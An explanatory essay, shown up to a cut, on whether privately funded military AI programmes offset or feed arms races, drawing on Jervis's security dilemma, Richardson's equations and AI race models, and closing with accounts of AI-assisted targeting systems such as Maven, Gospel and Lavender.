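# Military AI and private counter-programmes: whether privately financed AI offsets or feeds an arms race

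## How military rivalry feeds itself, and where private actors come in

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces and intelligence services use to sort intelligence, propose targets, plan operations, steer weapons, and attack or protect computer networks. Much of it comes from private companies, which often sell the same general-purpose models to civilian customers. Some companies, investors, donors and foundations have also paid for their own AI programmes to offset power that another actor gains from AI. These private counter-programmes range from a drone factory for an invaded country to a new research laboratory. Their backers usually expect them to make war or domination less likely, but the risk is that each one adds another competitor to the arms race.

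Political scientists had the same disagreement over battleships and again over nuclear missiles. Most of their concepts also apply to AI, though one of them fits software poorly.

### The security dilemma

Two neighbouring states can arm against each other even if neither wants the other's territory. Suppose the first fears a surprise attack and buys a decision-support system, which is software that reads satellite images and intercepted messages and proposes targets to a human officer, who decides. The first state can now find its neighbour's air defences far faster than before. The second state cannot check what the first intends, so it buys a similar system and moves its missiles closer to the border. To the first state this looks like preparation for war, and both states are now less safe despite the money they have spent.

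In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) defined the problem as one in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have such harmless options, and no authority above them can enforce their promises.

Jervis's main example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open. The Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, but no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half right. The German navy was a weapon against Britain, but the British often overlooked that their own fleet could seize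 German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

The difficulty remains even when states have good intentions. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so even a state that trusts its neighbour today has a reason to arm against the neighbour's next government. A state that regards its own weapons as defensive will also take any objection to them as a sign of the objector's guilt. Jervis quotes US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told a Senate committee in 1949 that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them.

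### Two models, two opposite policies

Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* gives two accounts of how such rivalries end in war. A teaching handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares them. In the spiral model, a state punishes or threatens a rival in the belief that this will improve the rival's behaviour. The rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state concludes that it was too mild and threatens harder, until two sides with only minor differences are close to war. In the deterrence model, the mistake is making concessions to an aggressor, who takes them for weakness and demands more. When the state finally stands firm, the aggressor no longer believes its warnings and goes too far.

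The spiral and deterrence models lead to opposite policies. If the spiral model fits, new weapons make things worse and conciliation is safer than threats, whereas if the deterrence model fits, arming keeps the peace and conciliation invites attack. A donor who pays for weapons, or an investor who founds a laboratory to deny someone else a lead, is therefore relying on the deterrence model. If the spiral model fits instead, their money intensifies the rivalry.

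In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) found that the two sides of the Cold War debate over spirals and deterrence disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted, not about values or their general view of international relations. Those who saw a frightened power defending what it had believed in spirals, while those who saw an expanding power believed in deterrence. Either reading can be disastrous if it is wrong. In the 1930s the British, with the First World War in mind, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, a policy that would have suited a Germany content with its borders.

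The MIT OpenCourseWare handout adds conditions on when to use threats and when to conciliate. Threats are safest against an aggressor who knows he is one, because he is only testing whether others have noticed. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor who does not know it. Conceding to a strong state is riskier than conceding to a weak one, because the strong state is more likely to think its threats won the concession. It also matters whether the thing conceded is cumulative, meaning that having it makes it easier to take more. People who fear a lead in AI tend to assume it is cumulative, with today's model helping its owner build the next one. If they are right, waiting to see what a rival intends becomes riskier.

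Spirals can also occur without misunderstanding. In other lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, "spiral model" covers only conflicts fed by misperception, as distinct from "tragic" spirals, which grow out of the competition for security itself. The distinction matters because better communication can help with misperception but does much less for two states that understand each other perfectly and still cannot both be safe.

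### Offence, defence and software

According to Jervis, how severe the dilemma is depends on two further conditions. One is the offence–defence balance, or whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defensive forces to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces for attack.

Some invented figures show why the cost of offsetting a rival's spending matters. Suppose that fifty cents of defence offsets a dollar of attack. If one state adds $100 million to its forces, the other restores its safety with $50 million, the first responds with $25 million, and the sums soon shrink towards zero, for a total of about $200 million. If it instead takes $1.50 to offset a dollar, the responses grow to $150 million, then $225 million, then more than $337 million, and nothing in the process itself stops the growth.

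The balance between attack and defence also affects how states act in a crisis. Where attack has the advantage, whoever waits may lose, so each side has a reason to strike first and knows that the other does too. The belief that attack has the advantage is enough to produce this effect, even if it is wrong. In 1914 most European governments expected a short war that the attacker would win, and they hurried to move first. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches.

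Jervis's other condition is whether a rival can tell offensive systems from defensive ones. When the two can be told apart, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and preparations for attack give early warning. Diplomats argued at length about this distinction at the disarmament conferences between the world wars. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga said it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that some cases were clear even if no fine line could be drawn, and most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly useful to an attacker. As a rough guide, Jervis classes things that cannot move, such as forts and fixed guns, as defensive, and weapons that depend on surprise as almost always offensive. Context can still change the classification. Anti-aircraft missiles look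 purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

Software is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. It has no range or fixed position. A program that searches code for flaws helps both the engineer who repairs them and the intruder who exploits them, and a system that proposes targets can serve a defending or an attacking army. Satellites can photograph tanks, but they cannot show what a data centre is computing, and an update can change a system's function overnight. It still helps somewhat to ask whether a capability depends on surprise. A secret stock of unrepaired flaws is useful mainly for attack, since it loses its value once the defender learns of it. Publishing a repair mainly helps defenders, although attackers can study it to find the flaw and then break into systems whose owners have not yet installed it. Most military AI falls somewhere between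 these two cases, and a cautious rival will assume it is meant for attack.

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition because they serve as testing grounds. They think that whether this makes war between great powers more likely depends partly on whether the new technology favours attack or defence. No one has settled which of the two AI favours overall. Their judgements are qualitative and give the direction of an effect but not its size.

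### Belligerent use, and who the aggressor is

Belligerent use of AI means a government's use of it to wage, prepare or threaten armed attacks or cyberattacks, whether the government calls the purpose offensive or defensive. This includes drawing up target lists with software, hacking with the help of a language model, and using autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. An army's use of a chatbot to run its payroll is not belligerent use.

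The definition sets the declared purpose aside because the parties usually dispute it. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, compares labels such as "aggressive" and "status quo" to the contested plea of self-defence in a murder case. The same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and the apparent motive may change with how far back one looks. Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly to gain leverage over West Berlin, which is an offensive motive. But he wanted that leverage largely to keep nuclear weapons out of West Germany and to prop up the East German state, which makes the motive look defensive. Jervis directs historians to the archives for an answer, but a government or donor that must choose now has no such records. He also warns against assuming that the state defending the existing order is morally better.

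### Four private responses

The most direct private response to belligerent use of military AI is to arm the state under attack. Private money can pay for drones, autonomous weapons or targeting software. Under the deterrence model, stronger resistance makes conquest harder and discourages others from trying it. This can backfire if the invader copies what works. It can also backfire because a state that has lost territory needs offensive weapons to regain it, and its neighbours may worry about those weapons after the war. The skills needed to use the weapons can spread too. Kempkey and colleagues point to drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and reached 260 in the first half of 2023, and to later reports that cartel-linked operatives had joined Ukraine's International Legion for drone training. As they acknowledge, the growth came before those reports.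 Only human skill has spread so far, not knowledge of AI. The figures show how quickly criminals can take up a cheap weapon, but they give little indication of whether the war in Ukraine taught them to do so.

Founding a rival laboratory addresses a different danger, that a single company or government will control the best frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time). A second laboratory with better intentions prevents that monopoly. The argument resembles one Jervis reports from the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The programme's advocates held that catastrophe was all but certain if the Russians got the weapon first. Opponents thought the American margin of safety wide enough to survive a Russian lead. The case for a rival laboratory also depends on how much damage a temporary lead could do. If it would do little, the founders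 have added a competitor and given the others a reason to hurry. Formal race models are attempts to measure how much faster the others would move. The founders' good intentions may not last either. Company law gives them some means of binding their successors, which heads of government lack, but boards change and investors want returns. The laboratory's models may end up serving the kind of state power it was founded to balance.

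Building defences for everyone comes closest to putting bars on a house's windows, which protect the householder without threatening the neighbours. If a company pays to find and repair flaws in software that the whole world uses, attackers must spend more and no state loses any protection. This holds only as long as the defences reach everyone. In 1936, according to Churchill, the German Foreign Minister predicted that Central European countries would rethink their foreign policies once fortifications on Germany's western border kept France out. Protection in the west had made German threats to Central Europe more credible. Defensive AI that reaches one country's banks and ministries a year before anyone else's could have a similar effect. Releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, solves the distribution problem but also equips attackers.

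A company can also supply a model to a government on conditions, or withhold it. It is then often trying to limit its own customer's power by ruling out some uses while permitting others. Its leverage depends on how much the customer would lose by going elsewhere. Jervis describes the same mechanism between states. A state that can credibly threaten to end a valuable relationship can extract concessions, as de Gaulle did when he threatened to break up the Common Market. Jervis adds that governments foresee this and may avoid becoming dependent. A refusal may therefore send the contract to a less scrupulous supplier. Kempkey and colleagues think it plausible, though highly conditional, that time pressure in a conflict would shift armed forces towards less safe systems if safer ones are slower or less capable, which would make such a supplier more attractive. Supporters of deterrence object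 separately that conditions bind only the governments whose suppliers impose them.

### Arms race or modernisation?

Many writers assume that all this amounts to an arms race. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) lists "AI arms race" first among the geopolitical risks of AI, and Kempkey and colleagues regard the dynamics of such a race as already observable. The term implies that each side arms because the other does, but two states can both build many weapons for other reasons. Jervis gives the example of missile submarines. One side's submarine-launched missiles do not threaten the other's, so each side could decide how many it needed without regard to the other's total.

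Armies adopt software partly as ordinary modernisation, for many of the same reasons that banks and hospitals do. A defence ministry with no enemies would still want cheaper logistics and faster image analysis. Domestic pressures can also lead armies to adopt it. One of the rival explanations of the Cold War that Jervis reviews is that the superpowers acted mostly from internal causes, such as party conflict in Washington and power struggles in the Politburo, and less in reaction to each other.

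Restraint by one government, or a private counter-programme, will strongly affect what other governments do if they are in an arms race, but hardly at all if they are merely modernising. Rising budgets are consistent with both. Better evidence of a race would be a purchase that specifically answers a rival's earlier one, or a programme that a government drops when its rival drops its own. Believing in a race can also start one, because a government convinced that it is in a race will see every purchase by its rival as an attempt to get ahead.

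Any particular case therefore raises three questions. Did a state's use of AI raise the threat that others perceived? Did the private programme reduce the advantage that the state had gained? Did a treaty, a technical barrier, a supplier's refusal or anything else limit the next round? Ordinary AI law does little to provide such limits. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts systems designed exclusively for military purposes, as Arda notes.

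## What formal models say about adding a privately funded competitor

Some formal models of arms races describe rivals who add to their arsenals indefinitely. Others describe a race to be first to develop a dangerous technology, in which rushing raises the risk of an accident that harms everyone. Donors who buy drones for an invaded country add to an arsenal, while a new laboratory joins a race to be first, so the effect of a newcomer has to be calculated separately for each kind of model.

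### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist and a pioneer of weather forecasting who also studied the causes of war. The Peace Research Institute Oslo, in PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, describes his arms-race model as a balance of threat and burden. Each country arms more as the other side's weapons grow, and less as its own become a strain. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, write the model as two equations, with x and y for the two countries' levels of armament:

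*dx/dt = ky − ax + g*

*dy/dt = lx − by + h*

The left-hand side of each equation is how fast a country's armament is changing. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how strongly its own costs hold it back. The constants g and h stand for grievance. A country with a positive grievance term would arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

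Armament stops changing when ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. If the first country then adds one extra unit, the second country's resting level rises by l/b, which in turn raises the first country's resting level by k/a times l/b, or kl/ab. Every further round multiplies the increase by kl/ab again, so the increases die away, and the rivalry is stable, only if the product of the two restraints, ab, is larger than the product of the two reactions, kl. In that case the first country settles at (bg + kh)/(ab − kl). If the condition fails and both countries have grievances, they have no level at which to settle, and armament grows until a treaty, bankruptcy or war stops it. Because the condition does not include grievance, settling a quarrel lowers the level of arms in a stable rivalry but cannot by itself stop a runaway one.

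Faria and Martynyuk add a delay between events and a country's reaction, to allow for intelligence work, parliamentary debate and factory construction. Even when ab exceeds kl, a long enough delay makes armament swing up and down instead of settling at an equilibrium. They put the critical delay at a third of an earlier author's estimate. Their conclusion that peace is impossible beyond it, even if both sides want peace, is too strong, because it depends on their assumption that a country also reacts late to its own costs. If a country knows its own budget at once and learns late only about its rival, ab > kl guarantees stability at any delay. A private supplier that delivers in weeks rather than years may still calm some oscillations, but speed alone will not stabilise a runaway race.

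According to PRIO, Ron Smith finds some statistical evidence that models of this type describe military spending in pairs such as India and Pakistan. Whether arms races lead to war is less clear. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews studies that found a link and later ones that found none for short bursts of arming, nuclear build-ups or races between bitter rivals. AI also has no obvious unit to put in place of x. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though they accept that it could include a race in military applications. The equations are still useful for working out how a third party affects a rivalry, as long as the numbers are not treated as forecasts.

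### A third party in the equations

In a hypothetical example, two identical states each have a reaction coefficient of 0.8, a cost coefficient of 1 and a grievance term of 1. Each state's level of arms, x, settles where x = 0.8x + 1, which gives x = 5.

A private programme now enters the model with a cost coefficient of 1 and no grievance of its own. It reacts to each state's arms at a rate of 0.3, so it settles at 0.6 times the level of either state. If the states react to the programme at a rate r, each state settles at 1/(0.2 − 0.6r).

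| How the states react to the programme (r) | Each state's arms | The programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It calms them (−0.2) | 3.125 | 1.875 | 8.125 |
| They ignore it (0) | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Mild alarm (0.2) | 12.5 | 7.5 | 32.5 |
| Stronger alarm (0.3) | 50 | 30 | 130 |
| One third or more | no equilibrium | no equilibrium | no limit |

Without the programme, the total was 10. A programme that calms the states lowers the total to 8.125, including the programme itself. A programme that alarms the states at only a quarter of the rate at which they alarm each other more than doubles what each state holds. If that fraction exceeds one third, a previously stable rivalry no longer settles at any level. This escalation doesn't require the programme's backers to be hostile, since their grievance term is zero throughout.

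The jump is large because the two states were already close to instability. If their reaction coefficient had been 0.5 instead of 0.8, each would have settled at 2, and the same mildly alarming programme would have raised this level to about 2.6. A private programme is therefore most dangerous in a rivalry that is already tense, which is also where donors and investors are most likely to think one is needed.

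The outcome depends on r, which in turn depends on what the states think the programme is for. r might be negative for a programme that repairs software everyone uses. A weapons programme could calm a state it protects and alarm the state it targets. The table leaves out that case because it treats both states alike.

AI researchers have used similar equations. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models offensive and defensive capability with two linked equations, which it traces to Richardson. A boundary separates starting points that lead to containment from those that lead to runaway growth, so an investment in defence that would be enough early on may not be enough later.

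### Racing to the precipice

A laboratory that tries to build the most powerful AI before anyone else is in a race that ends when one competitor succeeds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and each can move faster by skimping on safety.

Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then picks a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

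If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same level of safety, s, and each wins with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth se to it, so its expected gain is seε/μ. Its expected loss is ε/n, because its own safety level matters only if it wins. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. When s is below 1, each additional team lowers it further, because each team becomes less likely to win and so expects to lose less by cutting safety.

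Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
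| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding a third team raises the risk in all but one of the cases here. Halving enmity lowers the risk substantially, and in most rows it lowers it more than removing a team does. Risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions whenever the runner-up is close. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge if both enmity and μ are low.

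Adding a team can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the newcomer makes it less likely that a weak and reckless team will win. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 4, going from two teams to three cuts the risk from 4.7 to 3.1 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues still regard encouraging groups to merge as the most helpful step in reducing the number of teams, and would split them only in very specific situations.

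The model gives all teams the same enmity and the same way of choosing, but founders of a rival laboratory would object that their team is different. Suppose their laboratory always takes full precautions. In a three-team race with μ at 2, full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities, its rivals would choose a safety level of about two thirds, so it would start a third of a point behind them. The laboratory makes the outcome safer if it wins, but its precautions make it less likely to win. It helps far more if it can reduce the others' enmity, for instance by sharing discoveries.

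*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Philanthropists can partly avoid this shift because they bring money from outside the pool and can require that it be spent on safety. Commercial investors who want a return have less reason to impose that requirement.

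### Who can afford to enter

Armstrong and colleagues put a given number of teams in the race and do not ask how they got there. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Naudé and Dimitri (2020) that helps with this question. It is an all-pay contest, in which every competitor pays for its effort and only the winner collects. Each of two teams invests an amount x, and its chance of success is

*a × x / (b + x + the rival's investment)*

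where a is the highest chance its technology allows and b is the difficulty of the research. The teams want to maximise their chance of winning, but neither will invest so much that it expects to lose money. With a prize of 1 and a cost of c per unit invested, a team breaks even when total investment reaches a/c − b. Naudé and Dimitri call this figure the competition coefficient. The team with the highest coefficient invests right up to it, and everyone else stays out, because any further investment would lose money. Only teams that tie for first place can share the race. They concluded that the number of serious competitors would probably never be very large.

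The conclusion depends on what the leading team wants, because a leader that seeks profit can invest little enough for a determined newcomer to enter. In another example, the leader has a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = 0.1, and a weaker team has a = 0.4 and the same b and c. Their coefficients are 4 and 3. If both want above all to win, the leader invests 4, the weaker team stays out, and the leader has a 40 per cent chance of success. If the leader wants profit instead, while the weaker team still wants above all to win, the leader invests only 0.8 and the weaker team enters with 2.2. The weaker team then has a 22 per cent chance of winning, against 10 per cent for the leader.

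A donor can change the outcome more directly. If a donor pays a third of the weaker team's costs, that team's coefficient rises from 3 to 5, above the leader's 4. In the model, the leader then drops out and the newcomer replaces it, so the number of teams doesn't grow. Real incumbents are unlikely to drop out so readily because they have staff, customers and other products. The rule that keeps weaker teams out also no longer holds if the donor is willing to lose money, so the number of teams can grow.

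Naudé and Dimitri also consider an intermediate prize, meaning a reward for an AI that is advanced but not dominant. Such a prize raises the amount every team can afford to invest, and so raises the chance that one of them builds the dominant AI. A military contract is a good example, because a laboratory that sells targeting software or a secure chatbot to a defence ministry earns money even if it never builds the most powerful model, and can spend that money on trying to build it. Naudé and Dimitri think this makes public control more urgent. Yet they also propose that governments offer intermediate prizes, because they expect fewer teams to compete when the race costs more.

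These prizes would be offered through public procurement. A government that buys the technology can write safety requirements into the contract, coordinate the competing firms and pay for complementary inventions. The scheme also taxes whoever finds the dominant AI, at a rate that rises with the AI's danger. In the illustration, a tax above 80 per cent would drive out the leader. The scheme needs officials who can judge the danger before the harm occurs, and a tax that firms cannot avoid by moving abroad. It also needs a buyer that wants safety, and a defence ministry at war may use procurement to ask for speed instead.

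*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race with one large prize and a disaster that strikes everybody. In the model's "suicide region", firms invest and deploy as fast as they can although they expect to lose money, because they would lose even more if a rival arrived first. Making firms liable for enough of the damage removes this region. Sharing the prize with later arrivals also addresses the problem, by reducing what firms lose when a rival arrives first.

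### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the competitor with the highest score always wins. Research is seldom that predictable, and Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption in a model of two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state has a capability and chooses a level of safety, and its performance is again its capability minus its safety level. Better performance now raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it, and the model uses the term "decisiveness" for how strongly performance affects that chance. If one state leads by 0.2, its chance of winning is 55 per cent when decisiveness is 1 and 88 per cent when it is 10. Decisiveness is low while nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear and the better-resourced state will almost certainly complete them first.

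Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then greatly improves the odds of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, which leaves the laggard little to gain from recklessness, or that they are nearly level, in which case both cut corners. In the simulations of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. Armstrong and colleagues had found that information increases risk, largely because they considered only fully decisive races.

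The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use show both effects. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the United States would give up the race. He offered no proof, and the Americans, who believed they were behind, built faster. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and an American satellite followed within four months. South Africa kept its nuclear programme hidden and set off no race. With only one case for each combination of gap and secrecy, the cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. A mistaken belief about a rival also influenced work on the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would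 fail.

Backers of a private counter-programme usually want to deny somebody a lead, and they succeed by closing the gap, which in the model makes the leader less safe. In a fully decisive and open race with enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.67. If a counter-programme halves the gap to 0.3, the leader drops to 0.33. The backers are accepting a higher risk of an accident to reduce the risk of domination. They may still be right to do so, because a safe lead in the wrong hands can be worse than a risky race, and enmity in the model is only a crude measure of how much worse.

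Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a case in which the loser's conduct affects the shared risk, for example because each state runs hazardous tests during the race. Risk is higher in this case because each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, and the less capable side tends to be more careless. A newcomer that tests and deploys its own systems can therefore add to the danger even if it never comes close to winning.

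*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of states that can deploy a technology before they know how to control it, has a similar implication. When rivals are only moderately hostile, a lagging state deploys the risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Private help that lets it catch up could therefore lead to earlier deployment.

People in laboratory experiments also react to their position in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, under three levels of risk. Falling behind pushed them towards unsafe choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a game of this kind to more than two companies. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe moves raise the chance of a setback, but only the winner can suffer it,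 so the game captures the temptation to hurry better than it captures a disaster that strikes everyone.

### Two governments or many developers

Advocates of leaving the most powerful AI to governments argue that an agreement is easier to enforce between two states than among many private developers. If only the United States and China are racing, they can sign a treaty, monitor each other, and answer any breach in kind. Because they expect to deal with each other for decades, neither gains much by cheating once. With many private developers, any one of them can spoil an agreement for the rest. If each party independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, an agreement between two parties has an 81 per cent chance of holding, and one among ten has a 35 per cent chance. Ten parties also have forty-five relationships to monitor instead of one.

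The usual reply is that governments may have worse aims than companies. They command armies and police forces, and a government that controls the strongest AI could use it for repression or conquest. A stable bargain between two such governments might benefit only them. Those who prefer governments can answer that companies may also misjudge the risks or abuse their power. Game theory cannot settle this part of the dispute, because it takes the players' aims as given.

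More laboratories do not always mean more parties to a treaty, because a government can bind the companies on its territory by law. A treaty between two governments could therefore cover ten laboratories. A counter-programme adds a party when neither government controls it, for example because its staff and computers are spread over several countries or because it has already released an open-weight model.

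The case for treaties also depends on which game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, and only the threat of retaliation keeps them to an agreement. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race this way. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure. The formula does not include the risk of a shared catastrophe. If the multiple is less than 1, a joint pause lowers both states' measured security, and only a danger outside the formula could make the pause worthwhile.

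Once states take the danger into account, pausing can become the better choice for each if it expects the other to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites researchers who call this a trust dilemma, and calculates how large the losses must be before a pause serves a state's own interest. A state that is ahead has room to pause, while one that is behind is more tempted to cut corners. Resolving a trust dilemma takes reassurance more than punishment, and a newcomer adds another party about whom everyone needs reassurance.

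Companies can sometimes hold back without government intervention. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms whose research can move past a slowly rising safety threshold. Beyond it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one outcome, firms that are level with each other both pause if they are not too far past the threshold, and race if they are. But the firms can also race continuously because each expects the other to, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Secrecy that reduces corner-cutting in a single race can thus undermine an agreement to slow down.

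### When the newcomer sells to one of the racers

All these models treat competitors as separate. Several of their results change when a company supplies one of the governments, because that company is not separate from its customer.

In Richardson's equations, the rival counts the company's products as part of its opponent's arsenal. In the earlier example, two states settled at 5. Suppose a company now arms the first state at a rate of 0.3 times the second state's arms. If the first state keeps setting its own programme by the same rule, the second ends at 15, and the first at 13 plus 4.5 from the company. If the first state instead cuts its own programme by exactly what the company supplies, both sides stay at 5. The effect therefore depends on whether the private programme adds to public spending or replaces it.

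The cost term also fails for a company. The burden of arms on a state or donor slows the race, but a company earns revenue from arms and can use it to expand. In the earlier illustration, the independent programme reacted to both states and mildly alarmed them. If sales covered half its burden, its cost coefficient would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the equilibrium at 12.5 would disappear. A company may also respond to orders rather than threats, and lobby for more orders when the threat recedes.

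The model of Armstrong and colleagues assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other. But a company that supplies a state has little reason to fear that state's victory, and if the two work as one team, the number of competitors does not rise. With full enmity and public capabilities, the risk in the earlier table is 42 per cent for two teams and 53 per cent for three. However, the rival state may now regard a company it used to tolerate as an enemy, and the table shows how much enmity affects the risk.

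Emery-Xu and colleagues take each state's capability and budget as fixed and leave out the decision to enter. But a supplier changes its customer's capability during the race. Selling to the leader widens the gap, which reduces the risk of an accident in an open and decisive race but makes the rival more afraid of domination. Selling to the laggard does the reverse. Commercial suppliers also tend to sell to the public, so the rival can study or buy a version of the same product, and the advantage the customer paid for may be brief.

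## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Venezuela and Iran

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. It has used Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, and it helped US forces choose targets in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Israel had already used comparable systems in Gaza from October 2023. Journalists reported on them under the names Gospel and Lavender. Critics argue that such systems make attacks easier to order and rivals more afraid. The armed forces have described what their software can do but have disclosed little about how well it works.

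### From sensor to strike

Officially, all of these are decision-support systems, because an officer still approves each strike. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is the fullest public account of the American system. It draws on official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

Maven collects drone video, satellite images, radar data and intercepted communications. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets in the pictures with yellow boxes on the screen, and an analyst confirms or rejects each label. The software then lists the aircraft or other weapons within reach and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer picks one and orders the attack from the same screen.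 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the software can then process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

Palantir added Claude to Maven in late 2024. A language model lets officers question the system in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and sort targets by type or importance. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that such models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions. This is much harder than counting vehicles, and errors are harder to spot.

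The Pentagon wanted the software because its sensors collected far more data than its analysts could review. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

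The most quoted measure of the gain comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. Using Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares an exercise with a real war, and measures output more than accuracy. In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the corps's human analysts. The software has certainly improved since its first deployment, in Somalia. According to Lawfare, special forces there found it useless and disconnected it. The test results may be out of date, but neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has published a newer error rate.

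### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender proposes people. Some of what is known about Gospel comes from named Israeli officials. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said in an interview that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but its new AI-based system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by Israeli and Palestinian journalists in +972 Magazine, quotes the interview. The military announced in November 2023 that it was using Gospel to produce targets quickly.

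The account of Lavender comes mainly from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers interviewed for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). By their account, the software uses surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers trained it on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad so that it could find similar people in the rest of the population. An Israeli intelligence commander, writing under a pen name about a machine of this kind, listed suspicious features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Lavender scores almost every resident from 1 to 100, and anyone above a chosen threshold becomes a potential target.

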